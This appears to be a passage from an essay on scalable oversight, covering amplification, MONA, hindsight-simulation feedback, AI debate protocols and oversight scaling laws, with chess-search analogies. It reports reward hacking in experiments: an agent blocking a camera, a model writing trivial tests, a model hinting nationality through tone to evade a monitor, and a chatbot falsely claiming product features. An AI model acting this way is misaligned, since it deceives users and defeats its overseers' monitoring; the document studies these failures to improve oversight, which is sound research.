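Errors can also build up between rounds of training. In the task with 64 items, a long jump relies on two shorter ones. If the model reproduces its training answers 98 per cent of the time at every level, its accuracy is 98 per cent after one level, 94 per cent (0.98 × 0.98²) after two, and 53 per cent after five. Christiano and colleagues saw only a slight drop from one level to the next. Their training program helped by moving to larger problems only when the model could reproduce at least 85 per cent of its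 current training answers.

An overseer can ask several copies of the model and take the majority answer, or check each answer before using it. The table shows how much this might help with the 50 parts:

| Safeguard | Errors left per part | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 36% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.12% | 94% |
| Majority of three, where 1% of parts defeat every copy and other errors are independent at 1% | 1.03% | 60% |
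| A check that finds and corrects nine errors in ten | 0.2% | 90% |

The third row is probably closer to reality than the second, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and even different models share many of theirs. If the errors cluster in a few hard questions, more than 36 per cent of questions will have no errors, but asking again will help least on the questions that do go wrong.

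When the model proposes the first step of a shortest route, the questioner looks up whether that step is connected to the starting point. The questioner also obtains a second candidate and, if both are connected, asks the model to compare distances. If sub-answers contradict one another, the questioner can return a question mark instead of a guess. These checks catch unconnected steps but can still let through a connected step that leads to a longer route.

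For many real questions, errors also matter less than the calculation suggests. An error in one cost estimate may be too small to change which transit design is judged better, although one false step can invalidate a proof. Amplification doesn't need a perfect combined answer either, because the model can learn from ten copies working together if they do even slightly better than one.

### Approval in place of later rewards

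Amplification gives the overseer help with forecasting. Another line of work asks what an AI system should learn from those forecasts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with the reward it earns immediately and all the rewards that follow. A system can therefore learn a plan that scores well for reasons its overseers would reject if they understood them, which is called reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with hacks that take several steps, none of which earns much by itself. Their method's full name is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, and it changes what each action earns:

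- ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + all later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without observing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see that each step is worth taking. The system gains nothing in training from a step whose only benefit is to set up a later trick.

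Camera Dropbox, one of three test environments, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and score twice. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. If the intended route takes 8 steps and the trick takes 20, the intended route earns 0.92 and the trick earns 1.80, so ordinary training favours the trick. Under MONA, the agent loses 0.01 for the step that blocks the camera and gains only what the overseer thinks that step is worth. The researchers based this approval on how well an agent doing the task as intended would score from each position, so the prospect of a second box did not increase it.

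The other two environments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code, and earned a reward when the code passed its own tests. Another copy of the model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, for example by giving them all the same expected output. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on thorough tests it had not seen. The setting is rather artificial, because the researchers had told the model to behave like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

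In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, and the monitor almost never penalised it. The model described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it warned of an extremely low margin. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

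### What approval leaves out

If the overseer's approval were a perfect measure of each action's future value, MONA would find the best possible policy. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval measures how well an expert would do after the action, which is a more realistic assumption, a perfectly trained system does at least as well as the expert. This is like a one-ply search that scores each result by how the expert would continue. The system can therefore beat the expert, but it won't usually discover a plan whose value the overseer can't see.

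Move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised its brilliance only after the game. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, and MONA would have trained the system not to play it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the score is exactly what the developers want. Where the score is unreliable, a plan that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a fault in the scoring, and MONA gives up the brilliant plans to avoid the exploits. The researchers don't recommend the method for today's systems, which they think developers can still monitor and correct in simpler ways.

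The approval does not need to be very accurate. When the researchers added random noise to it in Camera Dropbox, the agent could still do well without cheating if training also counted rewards from a few steps ahead. Counting rewards from too many steps ahead brought the camera trick back.

A learned judge might supply the approval more cheaply than a person. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this with two simple classifiers, one predicting whether the agent would end up doing the task as intended and the other whether it would cheat. The approval was the difference between the two. The first two rows below come from results that the MONA researchers had released:

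| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, as Heath acknowledges, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or find a way to exploit the classifiers.

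MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. The overseer has to catch this when judging the code, which gets harder as the system does more in a single step.

### Why running the plan can bring the problem back

An overseer who finds it hard to forecast a plan's results might prefer to run the plan and observe them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision after each summary, and used the quality of that decision as the approval for the summary. The model being trained quickly learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries again, because the frozen copy picked up the hints and made better-scoring decisions.

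Approval based on a forecast rewards a summary that seems useful to the overseer, whereas approval based on a trial run rewards whatever raises the final score, including things the overseer would not notice. A search has the same drawback if the value at the end of each line can be manipulated. In chess it can't be, because checkmate is the players' goal. In the loan task, the score rewarded decisions based on nationality, so examining the outcome more thoroughly only increased the model's incentive to cheat.

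A stronger forecaster can cause a similar problem. The researchers imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will turn out. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without explaining why. The overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it. An overseer who used amplification to make the forecasts would need to ask both whether a step is likely to succeed and why.

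### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach by showing evaluators an outcome before asking for a rating. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training favours answers like the highly rated ones. Someone rating advice they have just received has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that guess. A chatbot can therefore raise its ratings by making people too hopeful.

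The method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In the main experiment, a simulated customer asks a shopping chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the product has the required feature. The customer compares the service with that of another chatbot only after this simulation. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B simulated both the customer and the later events. The chatbots were smaller Llama models, each trained on 10,000 comparisons.

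The researchers scored every purchase by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. If a customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the more expensive one scores 0.77.

| Feedback used to train Llama-2-7B | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | True utility |
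|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When trained on immediate feedback, the chatbot almost always pleased its customers and usually misled them, for example by claiming that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. Training with simulated outcomes made it more truthful. The same pattern appeared when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

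They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, using a Llama-3-8B model for both. Participants rated the advice on a five-point scale, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
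| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a developer who relied on them would not have known which chatbot gave better advice. During training, though, a language model supplied all the feedback. To check that it could stand in for people, the researchers compared its preferences with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it agreed with the majority in all ten. Ten scenarios is a small sample, because a model that agreed with the majority only 80 per cent of the time would still match all ten about one time in nine.

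### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can remove the incentive to mislead. A false claim about a television may raise the customer's hopes, but it doesn't change the simulated television, as long as the developers keep the conversation out of the prompt that produces the outcome. This is an advantage over asking customers to guess the outcome.

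Training on simulated outcomes doesn't protect against the simulator's own consistent mistakes. Suppose that 60 per cent of one brand's laptops last three years but the simulator predicts 95 per cent, while its prediction of 80 per cent for another brand is correct. A chatbot trained on these outcomes will learn to recommend the worse brand. This can happen without any deception by the chatbot, because training favours whatever the simulator overrates, as it does with a reward model.

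The simulation can also leave out something that matters. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight said that only the more expensive one did. The customer bought it and found that the racks adjusted as promised, but did not learn from the outcome that the cheaper machine had them too. The customer therefore had no reason to lower the rating, although the purchase scored 0.81 rather than 1.

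A simulation must also stop somewhere. If the future counts for less with each step, by a factor g, and the reward per step varies within a range R, then what happens after step N can change the comparison between two policies by at most

error ≤ R × g^(N+1) / (1 − g)

With g at 0.9 and R at 1, this is about 3.1 for a simulation of 10 steps and 0.05 for one of 50. The formula assumes that the simulator gets every step right. Longer simulations cover more of the future but give the simulator more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and never recovers from a mistake, only 36 per cent of its 50-step forecasts will be right at every step, as with the 50 sub-answers.

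*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models that simulate environments, finds that the models' accuracy limits both programs that plan with them and programs that use them to check proposed actions. One way to keep a simulator accurate is to specify in advance what every action does. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) does this with a language model that plays the environment, and doesn't show that model how the agent will be scored. This works for a test whose designers already know every effect, but the overseer of a new business plan doesn't know every effect in advance.

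Simulations can also be compared with what really happened. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) starts from a real conversation and a written description of the user. Several simulators, each built on a different model, use the description to play the user. Judges then note where the simulated users behave differently from the real one, and a model revises the description. This catches errors in cases that have already happened, but a novel plan has no record to compare against.

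An AI system may also fail to benefit from an available simulator. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) let agents choose at every step between taking an action and simulating it first, but the agents did not make good use of the simulator.

The hardest case is when the simulator comes from the system being judged, which may be the only system that understands the work well enough. The shopping experiment is mildly encouraging, since the chatbot's own model did nearly as well as the larger one and the margins of error overlap. But the model mainly had to work out whether a product had a certain feature, and those features were already known. A model that simulates the effects of its own business plan will probably repeat whatever false belief made the plan look good. If its training also rewards it for good simulated outcomes, it has an incentive to make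 the simulations too optimistic.

Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback mainly because of what happened in the loan task. They would rather have overseers judge actions by foresight and use other methods, such as giving overseers better assistance, against single-step tricks like flattery. They point out that rewarding a system for how its plan turns out in a perfect simulator gives it much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator at least gives it no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulation lacks. Their objection applies less to the shopping chatbot, which gives one piece of advice and has no later steps to prepare for. It applies fully to an agent that works for days and can arrange early on how its later work will look.

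## Can debate give a judge the benefit of a search it cannot run?

When two AI systems debate, they do the searching, and each has an incentive to show the judge whatever most damages the other's case. In theory, this lets a judge who can settle only small questions settle very large ones. In experiments, debate has tended to help when the judge could check the claim that decided the argument, but results have been much less consistent when the judge had to trust a debater about it.

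### One line instead of the whole tree

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate for questions that people can't judge directly. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. A system wins only if the other loses, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

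"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she loses. The judge sees a single line of argument, in which each statement answers the one before, rather than a full list of the arguments for each place.

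A game between two strong players gives a weak player the same kind of help. A tree with 30 options at each of 10 steps has 30^10, or about 6 × 10^14, endpoints, and a single game reaches one of them. Even a novice can count the score at the end of a game of Go. If both sides have played perfectly, that score is the minimax value of the starting position, because each player has rejected every move that would have led to a worse result for that player.

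In the small chess tree from the first section, Alice might recommend capturing the knight with the queen. Bob answers by taking the queen with his rook. A judge who can only count material can then see that the capture was a mistake, and Bob doesn't have to show any other branch. But if Bob overlooks the rook's move, the same judge sees that White is a knight ahead and sides with Alice. The judge can check that the moves are legal and count the pieces, but has to trust that each debater looked for the best reply.

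### What the PSPACE result proves

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out how much a judge could gain. Suppose a judge H reads a question q and a series of statements, and gives a yes-or-no verdict in polynomial time. Alice argues for "yes" and makes the odd-numbered statements. She can force a win if

there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ such that … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes

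Alice chooses wherever the formula has "there is", and Bob chooses wherever it has "for every", as White and Black alternate in minimax. With no statements, the judge can answer only questions in P. If Alice makes one statement, the judge can answer questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check but may be hard to find. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes the version of n × n chess with a draw rule mentioned earlier.

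Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can settle a long calculation. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and she answers 41,538 and 36,962. The first figure is correct, so Bob challenges the second, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. In total, the judge does some additions and tests one number instead of a million.

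Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a debate the judge needs to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logical circuit, and Bob points to a gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs, which takes

log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits

For a circuit with about a million gates, that is 23 bits. The judge doesn't have to trust either debater about the disputed gate, because anyone can work out an AND gate's output from its two inputs.

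These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge correctly evaluates the point where the debate ends. It is easy to check whether a small number is prime but harder to decide whether a ridership forecast is reasonable. If a chess debate stops in the middle of an exchange, the judge still needs a static evaluation and can still make a horizon error. Irving and colleagues also warn that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They present the complexity result as an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

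Some questions need a longer debate than the judge has time for. Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by showing that a question is of this kind. For example, if a debate allows 100 moves and Alice says that the game will last longer, she can prove it by keeping the game going for 100 moves while Bob tries to end it sooner. But if debaters could win too easily by saying they don't know the answer, debate would never settle anything.

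### When neither side can find the flaw

The main theoretical objection is that a debater can make an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives another example about primes. Let x be the product of two enormous primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that x is not prime, so they know that at least one of her claims is false. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors, so Bob can't tell which interval to challenge. If he picks the wrong one, the debate ends at a true claim and Alice wins.

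The judge in this example judges the final claim correctly, but the verdict is wrong because Bob led the debate to the wrong claim. A strong chess player may likewise be sure that a sacrifice is unsound, or a programmer that a large code change contains a bug, without being able to find the flaw. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments also arose naturally outside number theory, in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

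### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Alice can no longer claim that an interval contains no factors without writing out the divisions, which would take far too long for a huge number. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

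They also cover steps on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes one because of a flaw in its method. She has to predict what share of people would agree that the flaw is there, say three-quarters. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

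This version assumes that small changes in people's answers can't add up to a large change in the conclusion. If the probability of a "yes" to each question shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion can shift by at most K points. The number of human answers needed depends on K, not on the length of the argument. With K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers, because the judge must measure agreement to within a fraction of a percentage point. The researchers chose those constants to make a proof work, so a practical version might need far fewer.

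In a debate about a chess search, Alice could write down a value for every position in a full four-ply search, and Bob could point to one that doesn't follow from the values below it. The judge would then have the benefit of the whole search after checking a single position. If Bob instead disputed a value at the end of a line, the judge would have to evaluate that position on sight, so the debate would still be limited by the search's depth.

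The method works only if careful people could have checked the entire argument given enough time. It also treats human judgment as correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about some of the steps. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) addresses the same kind of problem with protocols in which a single AI system proves its work to the judge without an opponent.

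### Betting on where the flaw is

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keeps the shorter kind of debate but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
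4. The debate moves on to that subclaim, and in the last round a person settles the question.

Alice can't profit from a hidden flaw that she can't find herself, because she gains in proportion to Bob's error and only if she names its direction correctly. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so he doesn't have to accept her conclusion. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error is about one point.

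Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with not much more computation than Alice uses, as long as she makes only a few subclaims at a time. Their upper bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims she makes at a time. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The proof also requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most do. The conclusion changes only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies are flawed, which gives a ρ of 4. A chess sacrifice that must survive all 30 possible replies has a ρ of 30, because if each reply has a 1 per cent chance of refuting it, and no two replies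 ever refute it together, the sacrifice fails 30 per cent of the time.

If only fragile arguments are available, the protocol rejects them even if they are correct. This protects the judge from false arguments of the same form, but it could rule out much of what makes search useful in sharp positions. The guaranteed reward for an honest prover is also small, at 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability, which had affected the main theorem.

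### Evidence that the judge can check

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels, six in all. They used Monte Carlo tree search, with 10,000 simulations per move, to choose which pixels to show, but they could not fake any. With the same judge, the true digit won for 88.9 per cent of images. The dishonest debater had to commit to a digit in advance. Without that rule, the figure was 74.4 per cent.

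*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate between language models on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Debate gave more accurate verdicts on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the judge hears no opposing case when that answer is wrong.

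The comparison with a judge who received no help is more informative. In reading tasks, only the debaters could see the article, but a program confirmed that their quotations were genuine, so the judge could rely on at least the wording of the evidence. Judges who saw a debate did better than judges who answered without the article, but no better than judges who could read it. In mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate helped a little or not at all. The decisive point in these questions was usually a piece of reasoning, and a weak judge who couldn't follow it had to trust one side. These models are now old, and the researchers prompted them to debate but didn't train them for it.

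Being able to check a few facts may not be enough, and it can even do harm. A dishonest debater can cite a true but irrelevant figure, and a judge who confirms it may start to trust the rest of that debater's claims. An honest debater can lose a good argument because a slightly careless phrase fails a strict check. The judge still has to choose the right fact to check, and the debate was supposed to help with that choice.

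### How oversight changes as the systems get stronger

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the outcome of oversight depends on the abilities of both sides. They had language models compete in four games and gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as the system trying to defeat oversight. They compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. In debates about questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, models with higher general ratings were better judges but not more successful debaters. Debaters may have gained little because their opponents were arguing just as hard, and the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

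The researchers used the fitted ratings to estimate how likely a trusted model is to succeed in overseeing one that is 400 points stronger in general ability. The trusted model may work through intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, but every step has to succeed:

| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
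| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape by an AI | 9.4% |

Debate does best, but it still fails almost half the time, about as often as a process with two steps that each succeed 72 per cent of the time. The estimated chances of success fall further when the systems are stronger. These estimates are also less certain than their decimals suggest, because they depend on straight lines fitted to the ratings, and in debates on another set of questions the judges hardly improved. The calculation also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other and don't cooperate to mislead the judge.

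### The critic's first message

In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested newer models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. After further speeches from both, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the whole problem but couldn't run the code or see the official answer. In June, the researchers added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

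Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 61 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them is right 61 per cent of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.38.

| Task | Strong model / judge | Solution alone | With the proposer's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
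| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
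| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the three pairings that gained on logic and code, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later speeches changed very few verdicts. The critic mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions, for example by giving an input that would make the program fail. The judge can work through such a counterexample, much as a chess player can examine a reply.

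On mathematics, comparing debate with the proposer's defence overstates the benefit of debate, because the defence made all three judges worse than they were with the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, full debate left the gpt-oss judge about the same and made the smallest judge worse. Only the larger Qwen pair improved, by about five points.

The researchers also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see whether the judges had checked the work themselves. In the three pairings that gained in the May study, judges had checked it in 91 to 100 per cent of the correct verdicts they gave after reading a critic. In the gpt-oss pairing on code, the rate was 67 to 82 per cent without a critic and 16 to 31 per cent with one. It also fell for the smallest judge. These judges summarised the critic's claims instead of testing them. Their critics were also no better than they were at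 telling right solutions from wrong ones, so trusting the critics could not have helped much.

Even the judges that did check relied heavily on the critic. On code, the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often just approving the critic's verdict. Such a judge benefits while its critic is honest and more capable than it is, but has little protection if the critic starts to lie.

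The experiment did not test that danger, because the critic was free to agree and had no incentive to mislead. One commenter said this made the setup a more elaborate grader rather than an adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted that it was not adversarial. Each judge also came from the same company as its critic, so they may miss the same errors.

Other recent results also depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments with 507 people and several language models on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though the drop could be chance. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of arguing. Compared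 with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3 per cent on average but made stronger judges slightly worse. An agreed answer is easier for a weak judge to follow, but if both models make the same mistake, neither will point it out.

### Optimising the debaters

Most of these experiments used debate only to reach a verdict. If developers also train models to win debates, the models may learn to exploit the judge, as they do when trained against a judge alone. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this without retraining any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A smaller Qwen model scored the results without writing out its reasoning first.

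The selection procedure is a shallow minimax search with the judge as its static evaluator. Suppose a wrong program scores 0.9 on its own but 0.3 after the most damaging critique, while a correct one scores 0.7 before critique and 0.6 after. A proposer optimised against the judge alone would submit the wrong program, whereas one optimised against the judge and a strong critic would submit the correct one.

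One experiment tested this on 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. With no critic, choosing solutions by the judge's score made the proposer less accurate on programming and proofs but more accurate on puzzles. Adding a critic reduced both losses. Optimising the critic as well made no measurable difference in any of the three areas, so most of the critic's benefit came from ordinary prompted critique. A rebuttal round helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

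This is encouraging evidence that a critic can make a static judge harder to exploit, but the sample is small and choosing among outputs is a much weaker test than training. The critics also had to answer without reasoning first. They sometimes listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge no longer accepted their claims.

### Weak chess players and dishonest advisers

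Chess can be used to test the same problem on people. In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong organised a few informal games of what they called deception chess. A weak player chose moves with advice from three stronger players, only one of whom was honest. The other two secretly wanted the weak player to lose. The weak player could ask the advisers why they suggested a move and compare the lines they gave.

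A weak player can follow such a line on the board and count the material at the end, but usually can't tell whether the opponent has a better reply along the way. An honest adviser can point out a better reply, but a dishonest adviser can then claim to have an answer to it. Unless the line soon ends in checkmate or a clear loss of material, the player has to decide whom to believe.

A handful of games shows very little about how well people do this. Someone who picks one of the three advisers at random in each of three games has about a 26 per cent chance of picking the honest one at least twice. The result of a game also depends on the opponent's strength and on what the weak player would have done alone. A more useful trial would give many players the same positions with and without advisers, and use a strong engine to score each move. Even that would test only how well human advisers can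 lie about chess, and an AI system trained against thousands of judges might be much better at it.

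## When should a static verdict be checked by search?

Chess engines combine static evaluation with search. They score most positions statically and search further where the static score is likely to be wrong. Developers can use a learned judge in the same way, accepting its fast verdict in most cases and sending the others to a slower reference judge. They can send low-confidence verdicts, verdicts that contradict one another, or a random sample, though each method misses some errors.

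### Searching until the position settles

Shannon proposed a rough test of whether a position is settled enough to score. A position fails if a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, if a piece has more attackers than defenders, or if certain checks are possible. The program would follow each line until it reached a position that passed, looking at least two moves ahead but never more than about ten.

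Engines now use a quiescence search for this. When the ordinary search reaches its depth limit, the program keeps examining captures and sometimes checks. The player to move can also stop and accept the static score, since no player has to make a bad capture. *Quiescence Searching*, a page on computer chess, compares the procedure to a "dynamic evaluation function".

Suppose the program searches the small chess tree from the first section to one ply and then starts a quiescence search. After White's queen takes the knight, the static score is +3. Black can accept that score or take the queen, which brings it to −6, and White can then take a pawn to reach −5. Black prefers −5 to +3, so the queen's capture is worth −5, as in the full search. After White's quiet move, Black can accept 0 or take a pawn with the knight. White's bishop would then take the knight and reach +2, so Black accepts 0.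 The program correctly chooses the quiet move without examining any quiet replies.

Lombardo chose his training positions with this in mind. The network for the Renegade engine that pkrisz describes in *renegade-net-36* also works best in positions with no winning captures.

In his lecture notes for UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999*, David Eppstein gives two reasons to search a line more deeply: its evaluation is likely to be inaccurate, or the line is especially important to the decision. In his program, the evaluator can return no score for a complicated position near the depth limit, and the search then continues. Far beyond the limit, the evaluator must return a score, so the search always ends.

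Whether to search should depend partly on whether an error in the static verdict would change the decision, since many errors would not. If a code change needs a score of 0.9 for approval, a search is more likely to be worthwhile when the static score is 0.88 than when it is 0.3, even if the judge is equally unsure of both scores.

Quiescence search misses threats that build up through quiet moves, as in Berliner's example of the trapped bishop. Similarly, a reviewer who looks further only when a test fails will miss faults that no test covers.

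### A shallow search on top of a learned evaluator

Maesumi tested how far a modest search can make up for an unreliable evaluator. He trained a network on 20 million positions to predict Stockfish's scores from searches to depth 12, then used it in an alpha-beta search five plies deep. In 500 randomly sampled positions, he judged 83 per cent of the program's moves to be as strong as those Stockfish chose at depth 23.

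This is a good result for such a shallow search, but a player who chose a weaker move 17 per cent of the time would do so about seven times in a 40-move game. Maesumi did not report how often the network alone would have matched Stockfish on these positions, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

The network was probably less accurate than reported. The reported average error of 0.85 pawns seems to come from converting a mean squared error into pawns without first taking its square root. Taking the root gives about 6.5 pawns. A few very large errors in lopsided positions could account for much of that figure, so the typical error may be far smaller.

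### Searching the verdicts the judge is unsure about

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 verdicts, of which 500 are wrong, and 300 of the errors are among the 1,000 verdicts it is least sure about. A search costs 100 times as much as a static verdict and, for now, is always right:

| Verdicts searched | Errors corrected | Still wrong | Cost relative to searching everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.0% | 1% |
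| 1,000 at random | 50 | 4.5% | 11% |
| The 1,000 least certain | 300 | 2.0% | 11% |
| All 10,000 | 500 | 0.0% | 100% |

The 11 per cent comes from 10,000 static verdicts and 1,000 searches, which together take as much computation as 110,000 static verdicts. Searching every case would take as much as 1,000,000. If the search gets a tenth of the uncertain cases wrong, 3 per cent of all verdicts remain wrong instead of 2.

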